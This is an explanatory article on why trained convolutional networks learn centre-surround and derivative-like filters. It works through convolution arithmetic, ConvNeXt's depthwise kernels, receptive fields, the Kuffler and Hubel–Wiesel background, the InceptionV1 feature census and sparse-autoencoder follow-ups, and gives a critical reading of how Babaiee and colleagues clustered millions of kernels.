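# Centre-surround and derivative-like filters in trained convolutional networks

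## Kernels, channels and receptive fields

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that slides small grids of numbers, called kernels or filters, over an image to produce an answer, such as the name of the object in it. The numbers start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them until the network's answers are good. A 7×7 kernel has 49 adjustable numbers, yet in one widely used family of networks, most kernels resemble one of a handful of shapes, even across separately trained networks. These are mainly a central spot, often with a ring of opposite sign around it, or a positive patch beside a negative one, as in an edge detector.

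In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee et al. (2024) sorted more than a million kernels into a few groups and matched most of the groups to formulas that neuroscientists use to model cells in the visual system. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee et al. (2025) randomly sampled kernels from the first, middle and last layers of ConvNeXt and HorNet, two networks of different design. The samples look alike at all three depths.

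*Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) describes some of the same networks more simply. It reports that kernels in the downsampling layers of MobileNets and EfficientNets, two families of small image networks, usually resemble Gaussians, which blur an image. A kernel with a central spot and an opposing ring has a quite different effect. Determining how many kernels are of each kind is harder than it sounds, as a small example shows.

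### One convolution, with numbers

Take a 3×3 kernel $K$ and a patch $P$ of an image in which one pixel is slightly brighter than the rest:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\-1&8&-1\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}10&10&10\\10&14&10\\10&10&10\end{pmatrix}$$

To get one output value, multiply each weight in $K$ by the brightness at the same place in $P$ and add the nine products: $8\times14-8\times10=32$. Then move the kernel one pixel to the right. If the rest of the image has brightness 10, the bright pixel now lies under the left column of the kernel, and the sum is $8\times10-(7\times10+14)=-4$. One more step gives 0. Along the row through the bright pixel the output runs 0, −4, 32, −4, 0. In general

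$$y(i,j)=b+\sum_{m,n}K(m,n)\,x(i+m,\,j+n),$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $b$ a single learned constant, the bias (zero in the example). Mathematicians flip the kernel before they slide it and deep-learning software does not, which makes no difference to a symmetric kernel like this one.

Now do the same with a blur:

$$B=\frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\2&4&2\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

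The output along the same row is 10, 10.5, 11, 10.5, 10. $B$ spreads out the bright pixel but leaves uniform brightness unchanged, because its weights sum to one. The weights of $K$ sum to zero, so it cancels uniform brightness and leaves only the local difference.

The two grids are clearly different as printed, but researchers commonly subtract each kernel's average weight before comparing shapes, as Babaiee and colleagues did before sorting their kernels. The average weight of $B$ is 1/9, larger than the 1/16 in its corners, so the subtraction makes the corners negative and leaves the centre positive, which makes a plain blur look as if it has a surround.

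### Channels, feature maps and training

A colour image is three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A layer inside the network also receives a stack of channels and produces another stack, often of several hundred. Each channel in the new stack is called a feature map, because its values show where in the image some pattern occurs and how strongly. Each value in a feature map is the output of one unit.

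Training works by gradient descent. The network processes a batch of labelled images, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong its answers are. Calculus gives the direction in which changing each weight would lower the loss. The procedure moves each weight a small step in that direction and repeats. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, trained their ConvNeXt networks on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, going through the whole set 300 times in batches of 4,096, or nearly 90,000 steps. The loss contains no term that rewards filters for resembling a spot, a ring or an edge.

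### Ordinary and depthwise-separable convolution

An ordinary convolution filters across space and mixes channels in the same step. For each output channel, it applies a separate spatial kernel to each input map and adds the results. With $C$ input channels, $C$ output channels and $k\times k$ kernels, this takes $k^2C^2$ weights.

A depthwise-separable convolution does the two jobs one after the other. First comes the depthwise step, in which each channel $X_c$ gets one kernel $K_c$ of its own and no channel mixes with another:

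$$Y_c=X_c*K_c$$

(the star stands for convolution). The pointwise step then mixes the channels at each position separately, with a plain weighted sum for each output channel $o$:

$$Z_o=\sum_{c=1}^{C}W_{oc}\,Y_c$$

The depthwise step needs $k^2C$ weights and the pointwise step needs $C^2$. The first stage of the smallest original ConvNeXt has $k=7$ and $C=96$. With these values, an ordinary convolution would need $49\times96^2=451{,}584$ weights, while the separable version would need $4{,}704+9{,}216=13{,}920$, about 1/32 as many.

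Engineers adopted the design for this saving. For studying kernels, the more important difference is that the ordinary layer contains 9,216 spatial kernels and the depthwise layer 96. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the two steps together are an ordinary convolution in which all the kernels applied to channel $c$ are multiples of a single shape, $K_c$. An ordinary layer can apply 96 different shapes to the same channel. Each of these kernels also contributes only one of 96 terms to a sum, and the other terms can cancel or complete it, so one can infer little about what the layer computes from its shape alone. When Babaiee and colleagues compared random samples of both types of kernel, the depthwise kernels showed clear patterns at all depths and the ordinary ones looked like noise.

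### Inside a ConvNeXt block

Much of the evidence about kernel shapes comes from ConvNeXt and its successor, ConvNeXt V2. Liu and colleagues designed ConvNeXt by altering an older convolutional network, ResNet-50, one step at a time to resemble a Transformer, which mixes information by attention instead of convolution. In one step, they tried kernel widths of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 79.9% with 3×3 kernels to 80.6% with 7×7 but did not improve with wider kernels, so they used 7×7 kernels in every block.

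A block with 96 channels performs these operations in order:

1. A 7×7 depthwise convolution filters each of the 96 channels with its own kernel.
2. Layer normalisation rescales the 96 values at each position to a common mean and spread.
3. A pointwise convolution expands the 96 channels to 384.
4. A fixed curve, the GELU, acts on each value separately: it leaves large positive values almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero.
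5. In V2 only, global response normalisation rescales each channel according to its overall strength relative to the other channels.
6. A second pointwise convolution brings the 384 channels back to 96.
7. A residual connection adds the block's original input to the result.

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, point out that only the first of these steps filters over space. Steps 2, 3, 4 and 6 each work at one position at a time, and step 7 adds two values at the same position. Global response normalisation is a slight exception, since it uses a channel's values across the whole map, but it reduces them to one number per channel, which can't be used to tell a spot from an edge. A block therefore processes the spatial arrangement of its input only through its depthwise kernels.

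The depthwise kernels hold 4,704 weights, or 6% of the block's convolution weights, and the two pointwise convolutions hold the other 73,728. The depthwise share falls as networks widen, because pointwise weights grow with the square of the channel count; *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026) makes the same point about the amount of computation. In the last stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny, with 768 channels, the depthwise kernels hold less than 1% of the block's convolution weights.

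ConvNeXt-Tiny has 18 blocks in four stages, of 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks, which together contain 6,624 depthwise kernels. Other layers also filter over space. An ordinary convolution before the first stage, the stem, cuts the image into 4×4-pixel patches, and an ordinary 2×2 convolution between stages halves the resolution. Lindeberg and colleagues' conclusion that the depthwise kernels entirely determine the network's spatial structure is therefore a little too strong for the network as a whole. Babaiee and colleagues left the stem out of their count in *Unveiling the Unseen* because the striped edge filters of first layers were already familiar.

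### A kernel is not a receptive field

A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect its value, together with the weighting of that region. In a first layer that works directly on pixels, the kernel and the receptive field are the same. In deeper layers, they differ in size and shape.

Size first. Put one 3×3 convolution on top of another and each unit in the second layer depends on a 5×5 patch of the image, although neither kernel is wider than three. Downsampling speeds up the growth, because one step on a coarse feature map covers several pixels of the original. A layer of kernel width $k$ adds $(k-1)$ times the current step length to the width of the receptive field. The layer sizes that Liu and colleagues give for ConvNeXt-Tiny yield:

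| Position in ConvNeXt-Tiny | Kernel width in the blocks | One step on the map, in image pixels | Width of receptive field, in image pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the stem | – | 4 | 4 |
| End of stage 1 | 7 | 4 | 76 |
| End of stage 2 | 7 | 8 | 224 |
| End of stage 3 | 7 | 16 | 1,096 |
| End of stage 4 | 7 | 32 | 1,688 |

The training images are 224 pixels wide. After only six of the 18 blocks the receptive field is as wide as the image, and from there on it extends past the borders. The kernels stay at 7×7 throughout. (These are outer limits; pixels near the rim usually have very little influence.)

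Stacking convolutional layers can also change how the inputs are weighted. If the layers have no nonlinear step between them, the stack is a single convolution with a wider kernel. *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* (2026) restates and builds on this standard fact. In one dimension, the blur (1, 2, 1) followed by the edge kernel (−1, 0, 1) gives the combined kernel (−1, −2, 0, 2, 1), a broader and smoother edge detector.

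Mixing channels can produce a shape that none of the kernels has. Suppose two channels carry the same map, and one depthwise kernel blurs it narrowly with weights (0, 4, 8, 4, 0)/16 while another blurs it more widely with (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16. A pointwise step that subtracts the second result from the first is equivalent to applying the kernel (−1, 0, 2, 0, −1)/16. The resulting unit has a receptive field with a positive centre and a negative surround, although neither blur has a negative weight. A residual connection can have a similar effect, because if a block outputs a negated blur of its input, adding the input back gives the input minus its blur. A network can therefore have centre-surround receptive fields without any centre-surround kernels, so the number of kernels with a real surround is not a measure of how many units have one.

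Because working networks have nonlinear steps between layers, no single fixed kernel describes a deep unit. The unit's weighting of the input changes with the image, so researchers have to measure it by varying the input, whereas they can read depthwise kernels directly from the trained weights.

### Where the names come from

The terms "centre" and "surround" come from experiments on cats. Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, recorded from single ganglion cells, the output cells of the retina, while he moved a spot of light 0.2 mm wide over the retina. One cell fired while the light was on at the centre of its field. When he moved the spot half a millimetre away, the cell fired only after the light went off, and at a place in between it did both. Cells like this one are called on-centre, and those with the reverse arrangement, which he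 also found, are called off-centre.

Kuffler took the term "receptive field" from Haldan Keffer Hartline, who had used it for the area of retina where light makes a given cell fire, and widened it to include any area that excites or inhibits the cell. The fields he measured were 0.8 to 2 mm across, and many were irregular. Under bright background light, some cells lost the surround response and gave only the response typical of their centre. The surround response returned when he dimmed the background or left the eye in darkness for several minutes.

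In 1965 R. W. Rodieck modelled such a field as a difference of Gaussians (DoG), a narrow bell-shaped curve minus a wider one. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) applied this model to depthwise kernels in *Neural Echos*, and in *Unveiling the Unseen* the same group labels the DoG shape "On-Centre" and its negative "Off-Centre". These labels are looser than the original terms for receptive fields. *Neural Echos* rescales every kernel to run from 0 to 1 before sorting, which erases the signs of the weights. Its two classes are kernels with larger weights in the middle and kernels with larger weights around the middle, so a kernel that only blurs the image fits the first class.

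The edge-like kernels also have a biological counterpart. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, extended the mapping of single cells from the retina to the brain. A cell there may respond most strongly to a bar of one orientation (*An adaptable neuromorphic model of orientation selectivity based on floating gate dynamics*). Hubel and Wiesel called cells "simple" if they had distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions that add up roughly linearly and balance each other in diffuse light (*Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*). A kernel whose weights sum to zero has the same balance.

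All of these biologists were mapping receptive fields. Kuffler's ganglion cell receives signals from the light receptors through intermediate cells, so its counterpart in a network is a unit some layers deep, together with the layers below it. A depthwise kernel in the last stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny, by contrast, is a set of 49 weights applied to one of 768 feature maps, at positions 32 image pixels apart. It may have the same profile as a retinal receptive field, but it compares the strength of a learned feature at neighbouring positions rather than the brightness of the image.

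## Filters in first layers and in ordinary convolutions

The first layer of an image network is the easiest to interpret because its input channels are red, green and blue, so anyone can print one of its kernels as a small colour picture. Researchers have done this routinely since AlexNet, the network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012. AlexNet's first layer is an ordinary convolution with 96 kernels, each covering 11 × 11 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 363 weights per kernel.

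### Stripes and colour blobs

Many of the AlexNet kernels are patches of parallel stripes that fade out towards the border, at various angles and stripe widths. Others are coloured blobs, or soft transitions between two contrasting colours. The usual formula for the striped ones is the Gabor filter, a wave multiplied by a bell curve:

$$g(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\varphi\right)$$

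Here $x'$ and $y'$ are the coordinates after a rotation to the filter's own angle, $\sigma$ sets the size of the patch, $\gamma$ its elongation, $\lambda$ the length of one light-dark cycle and $\varphi$ the position of the wave. With $\varphi=0$, a light stripe lies between two dark ones, and the filter detects lines. With $\varphi=90°$, one side is light and the other dark, and the filter detects edges. A Gabor filter can also be nearly a blur. If $\varphi=0$ and $\sigma$ is only an eighth of $\lambda$, the bell curve weakens the negative parts of the wave so much that the dark flanks reach less than 2% of the strength of the centre.

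Krizhevsky and his colleagues split AlexNet across two graphics processors that exchanged data only at certain layers. The first-layer kernels on one processor came out mostly colourless and those on the other mostly coloured, and the same division appeared every time they trained the network. Other designs don't separate colourless and coloured kernels so neatly. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, point out that the first layer of ZFNet, a close relative of AlexNet, mixes edge and colour information.

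These descriptions don't include a plain light spot with a dark ring, the shape Kuffler found in the cat's retina. In animals, centre-surround cells come first and oriented cells later, but ordinary convolutional networks typically begin with oriented edges, as Harris and colleagues note, unless the designer adds a narrow layer early on. In a first layer, the kernel and the receptive field are the same thing, so the filters can be compared directly with the retina.

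### Patch layers in newer networks

The first layer of a vision transformer or ConvNeXt instead cuts the image into patches that don't overlap and applies each filter once per patch. Babaiee and colleagues write that these patch layers learn Gabor-like filters, but for evidence they cite the AlexNet paper, and AlexNet has no patch layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the vision transformer in 2020, plotted the principal components of its patch filters, which are the few patterns that account for most of the variation among them. These components are smooth blobs and stripes, similar to AlexNet's filters. However, principal components summarize the whole set, so they can be smooth even when the individual filters are not.

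There are also reasons to expect only a loose resemblance. A ConvNeXt patch is 4 pixels wide, enough for two light-dark cycles at most, whereas an AlexNet kernel has room for five. AlexNet's kernels move 4 pixels at a time and so overlap by 7, so several positions of the same kernel cover any thin line in the image, but only one does in a patch layer. The patch layer of ConvNeXt-Tiny also turns the 48 numbers in a patch ($4\times4\times3$) into 96 channels, so almost any set of weights, even random ones, would preserve all the information in the patch. The need to keep information therefore wouldn't explain any stripes that appear there.

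### A census of InceptionV1

The most detailed record of what early layers contain comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 Google network that Chris Olah and others at OpenAI studied in a project called Circuits. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues explained in *Zoom In* (2020) that they considered single neurons, and even single weights, worth serious study. They call a whole channel a neuron, because all the units in a channel share the same weights. Olah's group sorted the 1,056 channels of the first five layers into families by hand, looking at photographs that excite each channel, images they had optimised to excite it, and its weights to the layers before and after.

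| Layer | Convolution | Channels | Families that appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | Edge detectors that ignore which side is dark, more tolerant colour contrast |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, colour centre-surround |
| mixed3a | several widths in parallel | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, black-and-white detectors, colour centre-surround |
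| mixed3b | several widths in parallel | 480 | Object boundaries, spirals, fur, small heads, colour centre-surround |

In InceptionV1's first layer, 85% of the filters detect lines or contrasting colours, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the catalogue. The filters are messier than those of other networks. Olah's group suspects this is because the training signal reached the early layers only weakly, since InceptionV1 predates the techniques that make deep networks much easier to train.

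The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs, each the negative of the other. The next step, the ReLU function, replaces negative values with zero, so a single filter with response $r$ passes on only $\max(r,0)$. A filter that responds to an edge therefore passes on zero when the edge's light and dark sides are swapped. Its negative passes on $\max(-r,0)$, and the two outputs sum to $|r|$. The second layer combines such pairs into edge detectors that respond whichever side is dark.

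Centre-surround channels first appear in the third layer, after the oriented filters, and the main families of them compare colours. Detecting a blue spot on yellow takes just two input maps. Suppose one map is 1 wherever the image is blue and 0 elsewhere, and another does the same for yellow. Apply these kernels, add the results and set the bias to −8:

$$K_{\text{blue}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&8&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_{\text{yellow}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&0&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

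A blue pixel surrounded by yellow gives $8+8-8=8$. Uniform blue and uniform yellow each give $8-8=0$. A yellow pixel surrounded by blue gives −8, which the ReLU turns into 0. The channel therefore responds to a blue centre in a yellow surround, although neither kernel has a negative weight. Both kernels have a mean of 8/9, so subtracting the mean, as one would before clustering, gives $K_{\text{blue}}$ a negative ring and $K_{\text{yellow}}$ a negative middle. $K_{\text{blue}}$ then looks on-centre and $K_{\text{yellow}}$ looks off-centre. Both labels would be wrong for the kernels, even though the channel does compare centre with surround.

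It is harder to say whether the catalogued channels have an opposing surround in the biologists' sense. Harris and colleagues call a cell opponent only if some stimuli excite it and others of the same kind inhibit it. Photographs that excite a channel can't show that other stimuli inhibit it. The weights can, at least in part, and Olah's group did inspect weights, though they spent only a few minutes on many of the channels.

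Edge filters act like derivatives, because they measure how quickly brightness changes from one place to the next. Some channels at this depth measure changes in other quantities. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article from the Circuits project, describes a family of channels that respond where fine texture on one side gives way to coarse texture on the other. These boundaries often mark the outline of an object against an out-of-focus background. The channels compare the amount of fine detail on the two sides, much as an ordinary edge filter compares brightness.

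### What sparse autoencoders changed

The hand-made census has a weakness its makers knew about, which is that some channels respond to unrelated things. One channel in a later layer of InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network has more features than channels and so represents features as combinations of channels. If so, a census of channels would miss some features and lump others together.

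Sparse autoencoders are a tool for separating such combinations. They approximate the list of channel values $x$ at one position in the image as a sum of learned directions,

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

and training penalises the strengths $f_i$ so that most of them are zero for any given input. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers. One channel in conv2d1 that Olah's group had been unable to classify came apart into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. Among the curve detectors of mixed3b, probably the best-studied family in the network, there had been gaps at certain orientations. Newly found features, which no single channel represents, filled several of them.

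A "double curve" channel, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a fault of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. The double-curve feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew, as expected if this was right. Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count, so there is no corrected census to compare with the old one. But the old percentages are percentages of channels, and we can no longer treat them as percentages of features.

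The families themselves have held up better. For *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton ran InceptionV1 on each image in 32 versions, 16 rotations and their mirror images, and trained a model to predict the mixed3b activations for all 32 from the upright version alone. Each feature in this model therefore shows how it behaves under rotation. A curve feature matches itself only after a full turn, while a straight-line feature does so after half a turn. When Gorton mapped the features by similarity, allowing for rotation and reflection, they formed clusters that largely correspond to the families of the 2020 catalogue. A standard sparse autoencoder gave a less distinct map. This result covers one layer of one network, and the match is a judgement from a two-dimensional plot, but the model was trained without the hand-made labels.

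Both mixed layers consist of parallel branches with kernels of different widths, and the curve detectors in mixed3b are concentrated in the 5×5 branch. Gorton first assumed that each feature would be confined to a single branch, then tested this by training on all branches at once. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and many others were probably spread over several branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends the search to the next five layers and reports specialisation in every 5×5 branch and in two of the 1×1 branches. Kernel width seems to influence which branch a feature ends up in, but only as a tendency.

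### Why deeper kernels look like noise

In the random samples that Babaiee and colleagues compared, the ordinary kernels, from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, look noisy, while the depthwise kernels, from MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt V2, show patterns. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ordinary networks mostly use 3×3 kernels, and it is hard to form a recognisable shape with nine weights, whereas ConvNeXt V2's kernels have 49. But kernel size can't fully explain the difference, because MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet also use small kernels and their samples show patterns.

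The better explanation is that an ordinary kernel is one slice of a sum, $y=b+\sum_c K_c*x_c$, and the slices depend on how the previous layer happens to distribute its information over channels. Take one dimension and two input channels, with a spot kernel $K_1=(-1,2,-1)$ on the first and an edge kernel $K_2=(-1,0,1)$ on the second. Now suppose the previous layer had delivered the same information as two other maps, $u_1$ and $u_2$, with $x_1=u_1+u_2$ and $x_2=u_1-u_2$. Substituting gives

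$$K_1*x_1+K_2*x_2=(K_1+K_2)*u_1+(K_1-K_2)*u_2,$$

and the slices are now $(-2,2,0)$ and $(0,2,-2)$. The output is identical for every image, but the symmetric spot has vanished from the printed weights. With hundreds of channels, each slice can be a blend of hundreds of shapes. (The ReLU between layers rules out some of these exchanges, because it acts on each channel separately. It doesn't force the slices to be clean.)

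A depthwise layer doesn't allow such an exchange. Some outputs of the pointwise step will need more of the spot and others more of the edge, so the layer would have to apply both shapes to $u_1$, but it has only one kernel per channel. Almost the only changes it allows are reordering the channels, or rescaling one and undoing the change in the pointwise weights that follow. Rescaling by −1 turns an on-centre kernel into an off-centre one, so the sign of a kernel means nothing by itself in a plain depthwise-separable convolution. In ConvNeXt the equivalence is only approximate, because a normalisation step sits between the depthwise and pointwise steps.

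A slice of an ordinary convolution kernel becomes readable once we know what its input channel represents. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares a network's weights to a compiled program, which is hard to follow without knowing where each variable is stored. Olah and colleagues plot the 5×5 weights between an early curve detector and a later, more sophisticated one of the same orientation. The strong positive weights lie along a curve, so small pieces of curve excite the later detector when they line up into a larger one. The raw 5×5 slices act on a few mixed channels produced by a preceding 1×1 convolution, so to get this picture they had to multiply the 5×5 kernels by that convolution and ignore the ReLU between the two.

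Statistics can also recover some structure that isn't visible in individual kernels. For each pair of positions in the kernel, the products of the two weights can be summed over all slices. In the example, the sum for left and centre is $-2+0=-2$ before the exchange and $-4+0=-4$ after it. Every other sum also doubles, so their proportions stay the same. Any exchange that is a rotation of the channels, apart from overall scale, preserves these proportions. Principal component analysis without subtracting the average kernel depends only on these sums, so large collections of ordinary kernels are worth analysing even when single ones look random.

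In 2022, Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper published CNN Filter DB, a collection of more than 1.4 billion 3×3 kernels from hundreds of trained networks. They compared the distribution of kernels across datasets, tasks, architectures and depths, and concluded that pretraining can work on arbitrary images if the set is large and varied enough. They also found degenerate kernels in many public models. These can distort any count of kernel shapes, because a kernel with almost no effect on the output still counts as one kernel.

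### Do different networks learn the same features?

Olah and colleagues offer universality as a speculative claim: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They introduce it by noting that one of Theodor Schwann's three founding claims about cells, from 1839, turned out to be badly wrong.

The evidence in *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* is strongest for the simplest features. The paper reports that the first layer of every vision model examined consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. It also reports curve detectors, which are slightly more complex, in every non-trivial vision model examined carefully. For InceptionV1, it makes a strong case with seven arguments that certain channels detect curves. For example, the channels respond to synthetic curves at the expected angle, different channels respond in turn as an image rotates, and a version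 with weights set by hand behaves much like the original. The case for other networks is weaker because researchers found the matching channels by hand, and because networks trained on similar photographs might develop similar channels only because of the photographs.

The autoencoder studies, including the 2025 one on branches, examine only InceptionV1, so they refine the list of features but don't test whether other networks have the same ones. Crosscoders would suit a direct test because they were designed to find matching features in different layers or even different models, although Gorton adapted them to rotations.

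Depthwise kernels can be compared directly across networks, and the samples from ConvNeXt and HorNet that Babaiee and colleagues published in 2025 look alike from the first layer to the last. But the similarity is only in the shape of the kernels, which is less than Olah's group claimed. An off-centre kernel in the last stage of one network may filter a feature map that responds to fur, while the matching kernel in the other network filters one that responds to wheels. Conversely, two ordinary convolutional networks could contain the same curve detectors without any matching kernel slices if their earlier layers distribute the same information differently across channels.

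## Sorting millions of depthwise kernels by shape

Nearly all the figures for the frequency of each depthwise kernel shape come from two 2024 papers by one group, based mainly in Vienna and at MIT. For the earlier paper, *Neural Echos*, Babaiee and colleagues downloaded trained versions of three networks with ordinary convolutions (VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201) and six with depthwise convolutions, including MobileNetV3, ConvNeXt and HorNet. They rescaled each kernel's weights to run from 0 to 1, then sorted the kernels with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a fixed number of groups so that each point lies near its group's average. They chose three groups in advance, expecting one of on-centre kernels, one of off-centre kernels and one of leftovers.

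In the depthwise networks, one group's average kernel had a bright centre, another's had a dark centre, and the third's had no clear pattern. The same procedure gave no such centred averages for VGG16 and DenseNet-201, so k-means doesn't produce them from every set of kernels. In ResNet-50, one group averaged to a centre-surround pattern although the authors could find no pattern in the individual kernels, so an average over thousands of kernels can evidently have a much clearer pattern than the kernels themselves.

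Rescaling each kernel to 0–1 strongly affects which kernels are grouped together. If a 7×7 kernel has one strong weight, the other 48 end up near 0 when that weight is positive and near 1 when it is negative. In an edge kernel, most weights end up near 0.5. K-means adds up the differences over all 49 positions, so the background level affects the grouping more than the shape of the peak does. A kernel with its one strong positive weight in a corner would differ from a centred one at only two positions, so it would join the same group.

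Babaiee and colleagues took the muddled third average as a sign that the other two patterns dominate. But a group with equal numbers of left-facing and right-facing edges also averages to almost zero, however clean the edges are. They found many such edges in their next paper.

### One number per kernel

For *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million 7×7 kernels and more than a million 5×5 kernels from published models. They first plotted ConvNeXt's kernels along their three main directions of variation and saw distinct clumps, which suggested that sorting was worthwhile. Then they treated each kernel size separately:

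1. They subtracted each kernel's average weight and scaled the result to unit length, so that the squares of the weights sum to one. Because the weights now also sum to zero, a 7×7 kernel has 48 free dimensions instead of 49.
2. They trained an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle. Layers of 32, 16, 8 and 4 units led down to a single number between 0 and 1, the code, and a mirror-image decoder turned the code back into a kernel.
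3. They scored each reconstruction by its cosine with the original: the sum of the products of matching weights, after centring and scaling. It is 1 for the same shape, 0 for unrelated shapes and −1 for a shape and its negative.
4. They decoded 500 evenly spaced codes, looked at the resulting strip of kernels and named its stretches by eye.
5. They decoded 10,000 codes and compared every real kernel with all of them. A kernel received the label of its best match if the match was close enough.

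With $\tilde K$ for the centred kernel and $D(t)$ for the centred kernel decoded from code $t$, the quantity they compared with the threshold is

$$d(K)=\min_{t}\left(1-\frac{\tilde K\cdot D(t)}{\lVert\tilde K\rVert\,\lVert D(t)\rVert}\right).$$

The threshold is 0.3 for 7×7 kernels and 0.2 for 5×5 kernels, and kernels above it go into a class called "others". A code with more than one number would reconstruct kernels better, but the code was limited to one so that all the shapes could be laid out in a line and named.

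The decoded kernels form a curve in 48-dimensional space. The clustered share of a model is the percentage of its 7×7 kernels that lie within about 46 degrees of that curve (37 degrees for the 5×5 version in its own space). The autoencoder learned the curve from the kernels, without using a formula for a DoG. The decoded kernels were recognised as DoGs only afterwards, by eye. A clustered share of 97% therefore means that 97% of the kernels lie near the learned curve, which is a weaker claim than saying that 97% fit a DoG or one of its derivatives.

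The choice of models also matters. Of the 53 trained 7×7 models that the group lists, not counting one that it initialised specially, 40 are versions of ConvNeXt or ConvNeXt V2, so an autoencoder trained on that mix is likely to fit ConvNeXt's kernels best. If a smaller share of another network's kernels passes the threshold, the ones that fail may be shapeless, or they may have clear shapes that were too rare in the mix for the curve to pass near them.

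The autoencoder fitted 3×3 kernels badly. Babaiee and colleagues suspected that, in so few dimensions, the angles between kernels are too small to separate the shapes. They went back to k-means with ten groups and recognised spots and edge-like first derivatives among the 3×3 kernels of MobileNetV3. K-means puts every kernel into a group, so the share of 3×3 kernels that clustered can't be compared with the shares for other sizes.

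MobileNetV3 also has degenerate kernels, which can distort a count. *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* reports that almost half of the 3×3 kernels in the second and third depthwise layers of MobileNetV3-Large are zero. Rescaling a nearly zero kernel to the range 0–1 or to unit length magnifies any tiny irregularities in it.

### The labels

At 7×7 the strip has ten labels, and at 5×5 two more appear.

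| Label | Appearance | Formula the authors suggest |
|---|---|---|
| On-centre, off-centre | A spot that is lighter or darker than its surroundings | DoG and its negative |
| First derivative (four labels) | A light patch beside a dark one, side by side or one above the other, in either order | First derivative of a DoG in x or y |
| Second derivative (two labels) | A stripe between two stripes of opposite sign | Second derivative of a DoG |
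| On-centre cross, off-centre cross | A spot with arms along its row and its column | Tentatively, a sum of two one-dimensional Gaussians |
| Square on, square off (5×5 only) | A solid block pushed into one corner | None |

The full names of the derivative labels are confusing because "On-Centre dx" and "Off-Centre dx" refer to an edge filter and its negative, neither of which has a spot in the centre.

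The clustered share can't establish that the networks learn hardly any diagonal edges, even though all the first-derivative labels are horizontal or vertical. A Gaussian derivative, the slope of a Gaussian in a chosen direction, has a positive patch beside a negative one. A diagonal Gaussian derivative is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical one, divided by √2, so its cosine with each of them is 0.707, just above the 0.7 required at 7×7. An ideal edge at any angle would therefore pass at that size with one of the four labels, provided its width matched. At 5×5, where the requirement is 0.8, a diagonal edge would fail unless the strip happened to contain one. The random samples printed for each label do look horizontal or vertical, which is better evidence that diagonal edges are rare than the percentages are.

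### What a match is worth

The squared cosine is the share of a kernel's variance that its template accounts for. A cosine of 0.7 gives 0.49, so a 7×7 kernel can pass with slightly more than half of its variance unexplained. A 7×7 kernel whose variance was half clean spot and half unrelated noise would be a borderline case. A 5×5 kernel can pass with up to 36% unexplained.

This sounds lax, but chance alone would hardly ever produce such a match. Suppose every weight were an independent random number. The cosine of such a kernel with a fixed template averages zero, with a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of free dimensions:

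| Kernel size | Free dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Cosine required | Chance of matching one given template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 48 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 1 in 90 million |
| 5×5 | 24 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 3×3 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.8, if the 5×5 rule applied | 1 in 200 |

Comparing each kernel with 10,000 templates gives it more chances to pass, but most of the templates are near copies of their neighbours. Even if the templates were independent, no more than about one random 7×7 kernel in 9,000 would pass, and fewer than one random 5×5 kernel in a hundred. Random 3×3 kernels would pass often, which supports the paper's tentative explanation for the trouble with that size.

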